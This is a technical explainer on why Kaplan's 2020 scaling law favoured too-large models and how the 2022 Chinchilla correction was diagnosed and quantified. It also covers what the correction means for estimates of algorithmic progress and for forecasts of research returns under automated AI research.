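# The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction as a one-off gain in AI algorithmic progress

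## What was corrected in 2022, and why does it matter for returns to research?

The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction changed how developers of large language models divide a training budget between model size and the amount of training text. From 2020 to early 2022, many developers followed advice that favoured size. In March 2022, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind showed that a model could outperform one four times its size if it was trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same amount of computation. Within a year, some developers were deliberately training smaller models than the new advice recommended, because small models are cheaper to run. The correction also matters to people who study the pace of AI progress, because measuring how much improvement a given amount of research yields requires deciding whether fixing a mistake counts as improvement.

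### Parameters, tokens and the training budget

A language model predicts text using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of the model's size. Developers train the model on text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training program compares the model's predictions with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. D is the number of tokens used in training, counting repeats.

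The model's score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a simple estimate of it. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. Hence

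C ≈ 6 × N × D

for a dense transformer, the standard design, in which every parameter works on every token.

A developer usually knows C in advance, from the number of chips available and the weeks for which they are free, and can afford to train a very large model only once. With C fixed, a model twice as large can see only half as much text. So which is it to be, a bigger model or more reading? Developers answer with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many small training runs that predicts the loss of a large one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used this one:

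L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Under a fixed compute budget, shrinking one term increases the other. The compute-optimal split between N and D lies between the extremes, where the sum of the two terms is lowest.

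### From Kaplan to LLaMA, 2020 to 2023

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concluded from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters that the optimal N grows as C^0.73, which leaves D to grow as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the budget would then build a model about five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They also noted that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was efficient, because of hardware constraints.

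GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) says that Kaplan's analysis was the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". The paper's comparison with RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model of 355 million parameters, gives an idea of what was typical. RoBERTa-Large took about 50 petaflop/s-days of compute, as much as a GPT-3 model nearly ten times its size. By the 6ND estimate, RoBERTa-Large was trained on well over 5,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeats.

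Other laboratories copied the setting of roughly 300 billion tokens and increased the number of parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, December 2021) described DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, and Google's PaLM reached 540 billion in 2022. The sizes and token counts in the table below come from the developers' papers and from the survey of large models by Hoffmann and colleagues; the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

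| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA, smallest | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² |
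| LLaMA, largest | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected Kaplan's estimate of how to divide compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the optimum in three ways. All three estimates of the exponent for N were close to one half (0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against Kaplan's 0.73), which means that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should use roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. In practice, this means training on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model of GPT-3's size would have needed about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of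 the disagreement to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters in very small models.

To test their prediction, the DeepMind researchers trained Chinchilla on Gopher's compute budget. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most tasks, with about two thirds of the compute. The comparison with Gopher is imperfect because the researchers also switched to a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) for Chinchilla. They acknowledge, too, that these two were the only comparable runs at that scale. The case for the new split therefore rests as much on the hundreds of smaller runs as on these two.

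The formula shows that Gopher's main problem was too little training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists the fitted constants (A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34, β ≈ 0.28). With these values, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss, and its limited training data adds about 0.25. Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.08, but its limited data adds only 0.16. The total penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. A later re-fit of the same data, whose constants Pearce and Song print beside the originals, gives a smaller difference between the two models, but Chinchilla still has the lower predicted loss.

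Developers soon moved beyond 20 tokens per parameter. In February 2023 Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, objected that Hoffmann's rule minimises training compute but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which grows with N for each use. A company that expects many users may prefer a small model trained on far more tokens than the rule prescribes, even though a larger one would have reached the same loss with less training compute. The rule recommends 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion model was still improving after a trillion. Training beyond the recommended ratio, now called overtraining, began with the smaller LLaMA models, since the largest was almost exactly at Chinchilla's ratio. By van Duijn and colleagues' count, the ratio later rose to about 286 tokens per parameter for the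 7-billion version of LLaMA 2 and about 1,875 for the 8-billion version of LLaMA 3.

So the direction changed twice in three years. The 2022 change lowered the loss for the same training compute. Overtraining gives up some of that gain so that the model takes less compute to run.

### Measuring an improvement in compute

To compare a better split with, say, a better architecture, researchers express both in one currency. The compute-equivalent gain of a change is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given loss. With invented figures:

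- Old method: 8 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.0.
- New method: 2 × 10²³ FLOP to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of 4.

Algorithmic progress is the cumulative effect of such gains, not counting better chips or larger budgets. The gains multiply, so a gain of 4 followed by a gain of 3 cuts the compute needed by a factor of 12, if the two changes do not interfere with each other.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of 231 models by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). At that rate, a developer could match a year-old model with a little over a third of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinchilla scaling laws contributed the equivalent of 8 to 16 months of this progress, but its researchers caution that their statistical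 method is not reliable for estimating the effect of any single innovation.

### The returns parameter and its threshold

Forecasters use estimates of past software progress to study what would happen if AI systems took over all the work of AI research while the stock of computer chips stayed fixed. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) sets out this scenario in detail. Better software would allow the same chips to run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which would improve the software further. Diminishing returns would counteract this feedback, because researchers pick the easy improvements first and each new doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last.

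The returns parameter, r, measures the balance between these forces. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research quadruples efficiency. With an r of 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

The threshold is r = 1. Suppose cumulative research has just doubled. Doubling it again takes twice as much work as the last doubling did. Meanwhile, efficiency has grown by a factor of 2^r, and on fixed chips the automated workforce has grown by the same factor. The next doubling therefore takes 2/2^r = 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, which is less time only if r is above 1.

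If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes as long as the one before, and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long, so efficiency still rises, but ever more slowly. The calculation assumes that research output grows in proportion to the automated workforce. A fixed supply of chips also limits how many experiments the researchers can run, and training each new generation of models takes time. Eth and Davidson treat both as real obstacles that automated researchers could plausibly work around.

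Since nobody has observed such a loop, estimates of r come from the record of human research. Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and judge that software has probably improved faster. They give the most weight to language models among the fields they review, and rely on Epoch AI's analysis for those models' training efficiency. That evidence includes a correction worth 8 to 16 months of progress.

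Suppose software efficiency doubled five times while cumulative research doubled four times. Then r is 5/4, or 1.25, and the loop accelerates. If one of those five doublings came from the new split of compute between model size and training text, an analyst who leaves it out gets an r of 1, which implies no acceleration.

### Whether to count it

After March 2022, a developer with Gopher's compute budget could train a better model than Gopher. If algorithmic progress is measured only by the compute needed to reach a given loss, the source of the saving doesn't matter. The saving also came from expensive research. On this view, the correction counts as algorithmic progress, as the transformer does.

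The opposing view, which is partly right, is that a 2020 scaling study misled GPT-3's developers, and those who copied their settings, into allocating compute badly. An analyst whose data begin in those years therefore counts the correction as a gain but never counts the earlier loss. However, RoBERTa-Large was trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, far more than Hoffmann's optimum. It is only one model, and of a different kind (it learned to fill in missing words), but together with Kaplan's remark about typical practice, it suggests that in 2020 the field went from using too many tokens per parameter to using too few, rather than simply abandoning a good ratio.

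The correction was a one-off gain in the sense that the saving it offered had a ceiling and the field could make that saving only once. Being unrepeatable does not by itself set it apart, since nobody can invent the transformer twice either. A new architecture or a better optimiser can change the constants in the formula for the loss, which lowers the loss at every compute budget, and there is no obvious limit to how often researchers might do this. The Chinchilla work left the constants alone and showed developers which N and D give the lowest loss for a given budget. This is a recipe correction, a change in how people configure a method they already have. Once developers use the best N and D, adjusting them further yields nothing more, so the most the correction could ever save depended on how far their earlier choices were from the best ones.

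One-off gains bear on what economists of innovation call fishing out, the hypothesis that researchers find the easiest ideas first and that later ones take more research. A constant r can represent fishing out if the difficulty rises smoothly, which an r below 1 would reflect, but it is a poor fit for a large gain that happens only once. If corrections this large turn up regularly, they are part of the normal returns to research, and an estimate that excludes them is too low. If the split between model and text was an unusually large mistake, with few others like it left to find, an r that includes the correction will overstate how fast later research makes progress.

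## Why did Kaplan and Chinchilla give different answers?

The disagreement came mainly from how Kaplan and colleagues trained and measured their smallest models. They omitted part of each model's computation from their count and trained small models with settings that suited large ones. Both faults had a large effect at a few million parameters and little effect at a billion, so the trend line through all the sizes was too steep. The DeepMind researchers got the trend about right, although one of their three estimates also contained an error.

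### The best split of a fixed budget

A little calculus on Hoffmann's loss formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, gives the best split. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing a model size settles the amount of text, D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty, A/N^α, falls and the data penalty, the last term, rises. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying by N, gives

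α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss falls for a small percentage increase in parameters. The right side measures the same thing for text. If the two sides differ, a developer can lower the loss by moving compute towards the larger one. Substituting D = C/(6N) again and solving for N gives the solution that Hoffmann and colleagues print in their paper:

N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β)

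D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, where b = α/(α + β)

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

E drops out because it is the same for every split. A and B appear only in G, which multiplies the best model size by the same factor at every budget. The exponents a and b, which set how fast the model and the text should grow with the budget, depend only on α and β. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. For N to grow as C^0.73, β would have to be 2.7 times α, which means the data penalty would have to shrink much faster with extra text than the size penalty does with extra parameters.

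### Kaplan's experiment

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings. Embeddings are tables that hold a list of numbers for every entry in the model's vocabulary (and, in these models, for every position in the text). The researchers left them out of the count because including them made a model's loss seem to depend on its number of layers as well as its size. Without them, the losses of models with different depths fell on a single line when plotted against size.

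The training text was WebText2, about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A standard run took 250,000 steps with a batch of 524,288 tokens per step, or 131 billion tokens counting repeats. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, rose during the first 3,000 steps (the warmup) and then fell along a cosine curve to zero at the end of the run.

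To find the best model size N for a compute budget C smaller than a full run, Kaplan et al. compared learning curves partway through training and picked the model with the lowest loss at that amount of compute. In these curves, the best N grew as C^0.88. But the fixed batch of half a million tokens wasted compute on models whose loss was still high, so they estimated how much compute each model would have needed with a much smaller batch. This adjustment lowered the exponent to the published 0.73. A formula fitted to the learning curves, with training steps in place of tokens and no term for the unavoidable loss, gave nearly the same exponent, 0.71.

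Kaplan and his colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped early, though they suspected that such runs could use them. They also noticed a contradiction. Under their allocation, the training text would grow only as about C^0.27, but their results on overfitting implied that it had to grow as C^0.54. The scaling laws therefore had to fail somewhere, and they guessed that this would happen at or before about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

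### Hoffmann's three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues used larger models, most of them above 500 million parameters, and included embedding parameters when counting model size. They estimated the exponent in three ways.

- **Training curves.** They trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each with four schedules whose lengths varied by a factor of 16. At 1,500 levels of compute they picked out the run with the lowest loss and recorded its size and token count. The exponent for N was 0.50.
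- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and spent each one on models of many different sizes, up to 16 billion parameters. Plotted against model size, the losses for one budget form a valley, with models that are too small on one side and models that saw too little text on the other. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point. The exponent was 0.49, and repeating the exercise on a different set of web text and on computer code gave 0.50 and 0.53.
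- **Formula fit.** They fitted the five constants of the loss formula to the final losses of all these runs and obtained an exponent of 0.46 from α and β.

All three exponents are far from 0.73, but they imply somewhat different model sizes. For Gopher's compute budget, the training curves gave 67 billion parameters and the formula gave 40 billion. DeepMind built Chinchilla near the upper end, at 70 billion, partly because a smaller model would have needed more text.

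The paper also reports a direct test at a smaller scale, which gets less attention than Chinchilla. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's allocation and 2.86 billion under Hoffmann's. The researchers trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. The two recommended sizes differ by a factor of only 1.6 at that budget. Extending both trends to Gopher's budget, which was 576 times as large, gives about 480 billion parameters for Kaplan and 67 billion for Hoffmann, a factor of seven.

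DeepMind then tested the prediction at full scale by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, a model four times its size. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. This result needs some caution, because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, which is more likely to include the test passages. Chinchilla also did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on all but four of 62 BIG-bench tasks, where it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. Some of the advantage came from the new optimiser and a more precise copy of the parameters, which together lowered the loss of a 680-million-parameter model with no change in how compute was split between parameters and data. The test at 10²¹ FLOP is therefore cleaner evidence on allocation, while the comparison with Gopher shows that the prediction held far outside the range of the fitted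 runs.

### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the main fault in the earlier study was its learning-rate schedule. A model improves a good deal late in training, when the learning rate is low. Kaplan's team used losses from partway through long runs to estimate the results of short ones. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than short runs with schedules matched to their length would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule more than 25% too long noticeably harms performance. They also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss curves slightly, so projections from small models to large ones are misleading.

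However, a schedule that raises every model's loss does not necessarily change which model is best, and the DeepMind paper did not test whether this schedule did. Two teams studied the question in 2024, and both concluded that the schedule was at most a minor cause of the different answers.

### Counting the embeddings

Pearce and Song began with the parameter count. From the list of DeepMind's models they derived a rule for the number of parameters that Kaplan's method would leave out:

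total parameters = N′ + 47,491 × N′^(1/3)

where N′ is the count without embeddings. At a billion parameters the embeddings make up less than 5% of the total. At about 10 million they are half of it, and a model with N′ of one million really has about 5.7 million parameters. A thousandfold increase in N′, from a million to a billion, is thus only about a 180-fold increase in the whole model.

The same omission affects the compute count, since both teams estimated compute from the number of parameters. Small models seem to need much less compute than they do, so they look like the best choice at small compute budgets. At large budgets, the omitted compute is negligible. The best model size therefore seems to grow faster with compute than it really does.

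To test whether this was enough to explain the gap, Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann's loss formula was true and used it to generate artificial learning curves for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Analysing these curves with Kaplan's way of counting gave an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann's constants and 0.78 with a later set. Both are close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the formula's real exponent is close to one half. The weakness of the exercise is that it applies the formula to models thousands of times smaller than any in DeepMind's study, and nobody had checked that the formula holds at those sizes.

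They backed this up with a small experiment on five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. They also compared learning-rate schedules. Their version of Kaplan's procedure, with a single planned run per model, gave an exponent of 0.46. Six runs of different lengths per model, as DeepMind had used, gave 0.49. If the schedule had caused Kaplan's high figure, this change should have lowered the exponent.

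### Removing the gap step by step

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough diagnosis in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then changed one thing at a time until they reached Hoffmann's. They used more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes between 5 million and 901 million parameters and two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. The right-hand column of the table gives the lowest and highest optimal ratios they found across the budgets they tested.

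| Set-up | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

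The starting point is close to 0.88, the exponent Kaplan's team had before adjusting for batch size. The largest single drop comes from counting the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. This layer is as large as the embedding table at the input, but looking up a row in the input table takes almost no computation, whereas the last layer is used in the arithmetic for every token. Porian and colleagues suggest that Kaplan's models probably used one table for both purposes, which would explain why the last layer's compute wasn't counted. Leaving it out understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models in Porian's set and by roughly 90% for the smallest.

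Kaplan's learning-rate warmup was a separate problem. It lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than the smallest models should have been trained on in total. On a small budget, a model of the right size would have finished training before its learning rate reached its peak. A smaller model could train on enough tokens to get past the warmup, so it performed better. On a larger budget the warmup no longer mattered, and nearly all the extra compute could go into model size. Porian's team set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters, which lowered the exponent by another tenth.

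The last correction was to tune the optimiser. With half a million tokens in every batch, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size. They also raised one of the optimiser's smoothing settings for small batches, which had worked poorly without this change. The exponent then came within a few hundredths of one half on both datasets. When extended to Chinchilla's training compute, the RefinedWeb trend gave a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

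This final set-up kept the learning rate constant after the warmup, so the gap closed without any learning-rate decay. Matching the decay to each run had moved the exponent by only 0.03. Kaplan's long schedule hardly lowers the learning rate in an experiment of this size. No budget required more than 10 billion tokens, and by that point in a 131-billion-token schedule the rate has fallen by less than 1.5%, so all the models missed the benefit of decay about equally. Hoffmann's team was right that decay lowers the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that the benefit grows with compute, but decay has little effect on how large the model should be.

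Pearce and Song and Porian's team agree that leaving the vocabulary layers out of the count was a major cause, that small models need their own learning rates, and that decay is not the explanation. They differ over how much remains to be explained after the count is corrected. Pearce and Song compared their results with Kaplan's adjusted figure of 0.73 and found that the count accounted for most of the gap. Porian's team started from 0.88. When they kept the tuned optimiser but restored the faulty count and the long warmup, they got 0.72, almost the same as Kaplan's adjusted figure. Kaplan's adjustment had therefore already dealt with the batch size, and the count and the warmup together account for the rest. Pearce and Song did not examine the warmup, so they may have credited the count with some of its effect. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because the sizes of the steps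 in the table might depend on the order in which the corrections were made.

Porian's evidence deserves more weight because it comes from real training runs at about Kaplan's scale, with roughly a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiment. One weakness is that the team tuned the optimiser on models trained for 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured that ratio. They investigated this and judged the effect small, and the settings worked nearly as well on the dataset they had not used for tuning.

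All of these faults matter less as models grow. The last layer becomes a small part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the training run, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimiser's settings. Kaplan's line was therefore most wrong at its lower end, where the procedure produced very small models trained on more than a thousand tokens per parameter. Extending that line upwards gave very large models trained on too little text.

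Finding the right exponent did not in principle require Hoffmann's larger models. Porian's last experiment on one dataset used 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the search for optimiser settings used another 2 × 10²⁰. Together they used about a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-3. Porian's team knew which answer they were trying to reproduce, so the discovery would have taken more compute in 2020. Even so, the small total suggests that Kaplan's team mainly lacked careful tuning and accounting, rather than compute.

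### The error in Hoffmann's formula fit

Hoffmann's formula fit differed somewhat from the other two estimates. Its published exponent, 0.46, seems close to 0.50, but at Gopher's compute budget the fitted formula gives an optimum of about 59 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The formula's optimal ratio also rises with compute.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) set out to repeat the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the colour. This gave them 245 runs. They excluded five that had very high losses and fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

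| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Best N for Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best D for Gopher's budget | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

The last two rows follow from the solution for N and D above. With the new constants, the formula gives a model almost identical to the one DeepMind built, with about 18 tokens per parameter. The exponent for N rises to 0.51, in line with the other two methods. Because α and β are now nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by only about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute.

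The original fit was wrong because DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants. Such a program adjusts the constants until the error stops improving by more than a set amount. DeepMind's program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look tiny and ended the search too early. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version.

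The same fault explains why the original paper's confidence interval for the exponent was strangely narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455. The researchers had repeated the fit on random subsets of the data to see how much the answer varied, but each repeat also stopped early, close to where it had started. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

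The Chinchilla paper also rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, so anyone who uses the printed constants overestimates the data penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The refitted constants lower the total penalty from 0.30 to 0.18 for Gopher and from 0.25 to 0.16 for Chinchilla. This shrinks the predicted advantage of Chinchilla's better split by about half, so any estimate of the compute it saved depends on which constants the analyst chooses.

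The refit also has limits. Losses read from a colour scale are accurate only to about 0.01, and the standard error of B is more than half of B. The errors in the constants partly cancel when the formula predicts a loss within the range of the data, but not outside it. Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP and above, more than 170 times Gopher's.

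### Is 20 still the right ratio?

Later work has mostly upheld Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters for models trained the way DeepMind trained its own. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the fit under three possible readings of the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper, and each gives a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter.

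The ratio may differ with other data or training methods. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in 2024 that better text requires fewer tokens per parameter, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, found that year that their models needed more, and attributed this to improvements in modelling since Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues are sceptical of that explanation because their models included most of the same improvements and still gave a result close to Hoffmann's.

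The latest correction concerns Hoffmann's fixed-budget method, now one of the most common ways to plan a large training run. The method fits a parabola, which is symmetrical, to a loss curve that usually is not, so the parabola's lowest point can lie to one side of the true minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this happens even with noise-free artificial data. The bias grows when the tested model sizes are spread too widely or are not centred on the best one. Applied to the published data for Meta's Llama 3, the method recommends a model that is somewhat too small, the opposite of Kaplan's mistake. Czech and colleagues estimate that this would waste 6.5% of a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. Fitting the full loss formula largely removes the bias, although this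 was the method that had gone wrong at DeepMind.

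## How much training compute did the correction save?

Developers who trained large models between 2020 and early 2022 could have reached the same loss with roughly half the compute if they had split it better between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Published estimates of the gain range from a factor of 1.75 to more than 10. All of them come from putting a developer's choice of N and D into a loss formula, rather than from training two large models to the same loss and comparing the compute. The estimates differ because analysts disagree about which choice to test and at what budget. The error in Hoffmann's fit of the formula also inflates most of the estimates.

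### The published figures

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the study behind Epoch AI's eight-month halving time, estimates a compute-equivalent gain of 1.75× at the scale of GPT-2 and 4× at the scale of PaLM. GPT-2 is OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The study uses PaLM as the upper reference point because its developers probably trained it before the new scaling laws were known, which is unlikely for GPT-4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of 3.7× for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

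Those figures are similar, but they apply to very different training budgets. PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 200 times the budget used for the 3.7 estimate. At PaLM's budget, Gundlach's formula gives a gain of about 26, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 4.

Informal estimates vary just as much. *Algorithmic improvement is probably faster than scaling now*, an Alignment Forum essay, gives a rough, by-eye estimate that Chinchilla was a gain of at least 4x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary on Gundlach's study, describes the two allocations as about equal at 10²⁰ FLOP and the gain as roughly tenfold or more at the frontier.

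### Gundlach's formula for the gain

Gundlach and colleagues take Hoffmann's loss formula as the truth and imagine a developer who follows Kaplan's allocation exactly. They write that allocation as

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

Putting this N and D into Hoffmann's formula, with the constants as his paper prints them, gives the developer's loss in excess of the unavoidable part, E:

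L − E = 28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756

The first term is the size penalty and the second is the data penalty. Their exponents are the products 0.34 × 0.73 and 0.28 × 0.27. As the budget grows, the size penalty falls quickly, but the data penalty barely falls because Kaplan's allocation adds so little text.

The next step is to find how much compute the best split would need for the same loss. Under the best split both penalties shrink at the same rate, as C^−0.154, so the relation between loss and compute is a simple power law that one can turn around:

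best-split compute = 5.4 × 10¹⁹/(L − E)^6.5

Dividing the developer's actual budget by this amount gives the gain, which Gundlach and colleagues call M(C):

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, for example, the size penalty is 0.093 and the data penalty is 0.433, for a total of 0.526. The best split reaches the same total with about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less compute by a factor of 3.7.

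The table applies the same steps to other budgets. Its last column replaces Hoffmann's constants with the refitted ones from Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan's N | Kaplan's D | Gain, Hoffmann's constants | Gain, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 22 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 | 2.4 |
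| 10²³ | 222 billion | 75 billion | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 3.15 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 513 billion | 102 billion | 11 | 5.5 |

With Hoffmann's constants, the two allocations agree at about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the correction saves nothing there. Below that point the gain rises again, to about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, because Kaplan's line then gives models that are too small. So the correction's compute-equivalent gain is scale-dependent, meaning that it changes with the amount of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and that researchers found it soon afterwards. The first part of that explanation fits the table well, since a developer with 10²⁰ FLOP would have lost only about a fifth of the compute budget. The second part fits less well, because GPT-3 was already large enough for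 the mistake to matter and came out almost two years before Chinchilla.

Gundlach and colleagues also give an approximation for budgets of roughly 10²³ FLOP or more, M ≈ 6.13 × 10⁻¹² × C^0.508. It is much too low at the bottom of that range, giving 3.0 at 10²³ FLOP, compared with 7.3 from the full expression. The approximation leaves out the size penalty, which is only 13% of the total at that budget, but the total is raised to the power of 6.5, so the result is too low by a factor of about 2.5.

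That exponent makes every estimate of the saving sensitive to small errors in the loss. With Hoffmann's constants, lowering the penalty by 10% is equivalent to doubling the compute. Two analysts with similar estimates of a model's loss can therefore differ by a factor of two on how much compute its developer wasted.

The estimated gain also depends on the compute budget. In the study's main text, Gundlach and colleagues describe the gain as below 10 across much of the range of compute in use today. Their formula passes 10 at about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3, so Forethought's reading of "10x or more" at the frontier is consistent with the formula. The 3.7 figure uses a budget taken from a trend line through notable models, extended to 2023. The largest models are far above that line, and GPT-3 used 24 times that budget three years earlier. According to *Linkpost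 on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, an earlier version of the study set its frontier for 2025 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives a gain of 9.4 at that budget.

### What did Kaplan recommend?

M(C) depends on what a faithful follower of Kaplan would have done, and Kaplan's paper can be read in more than one way.

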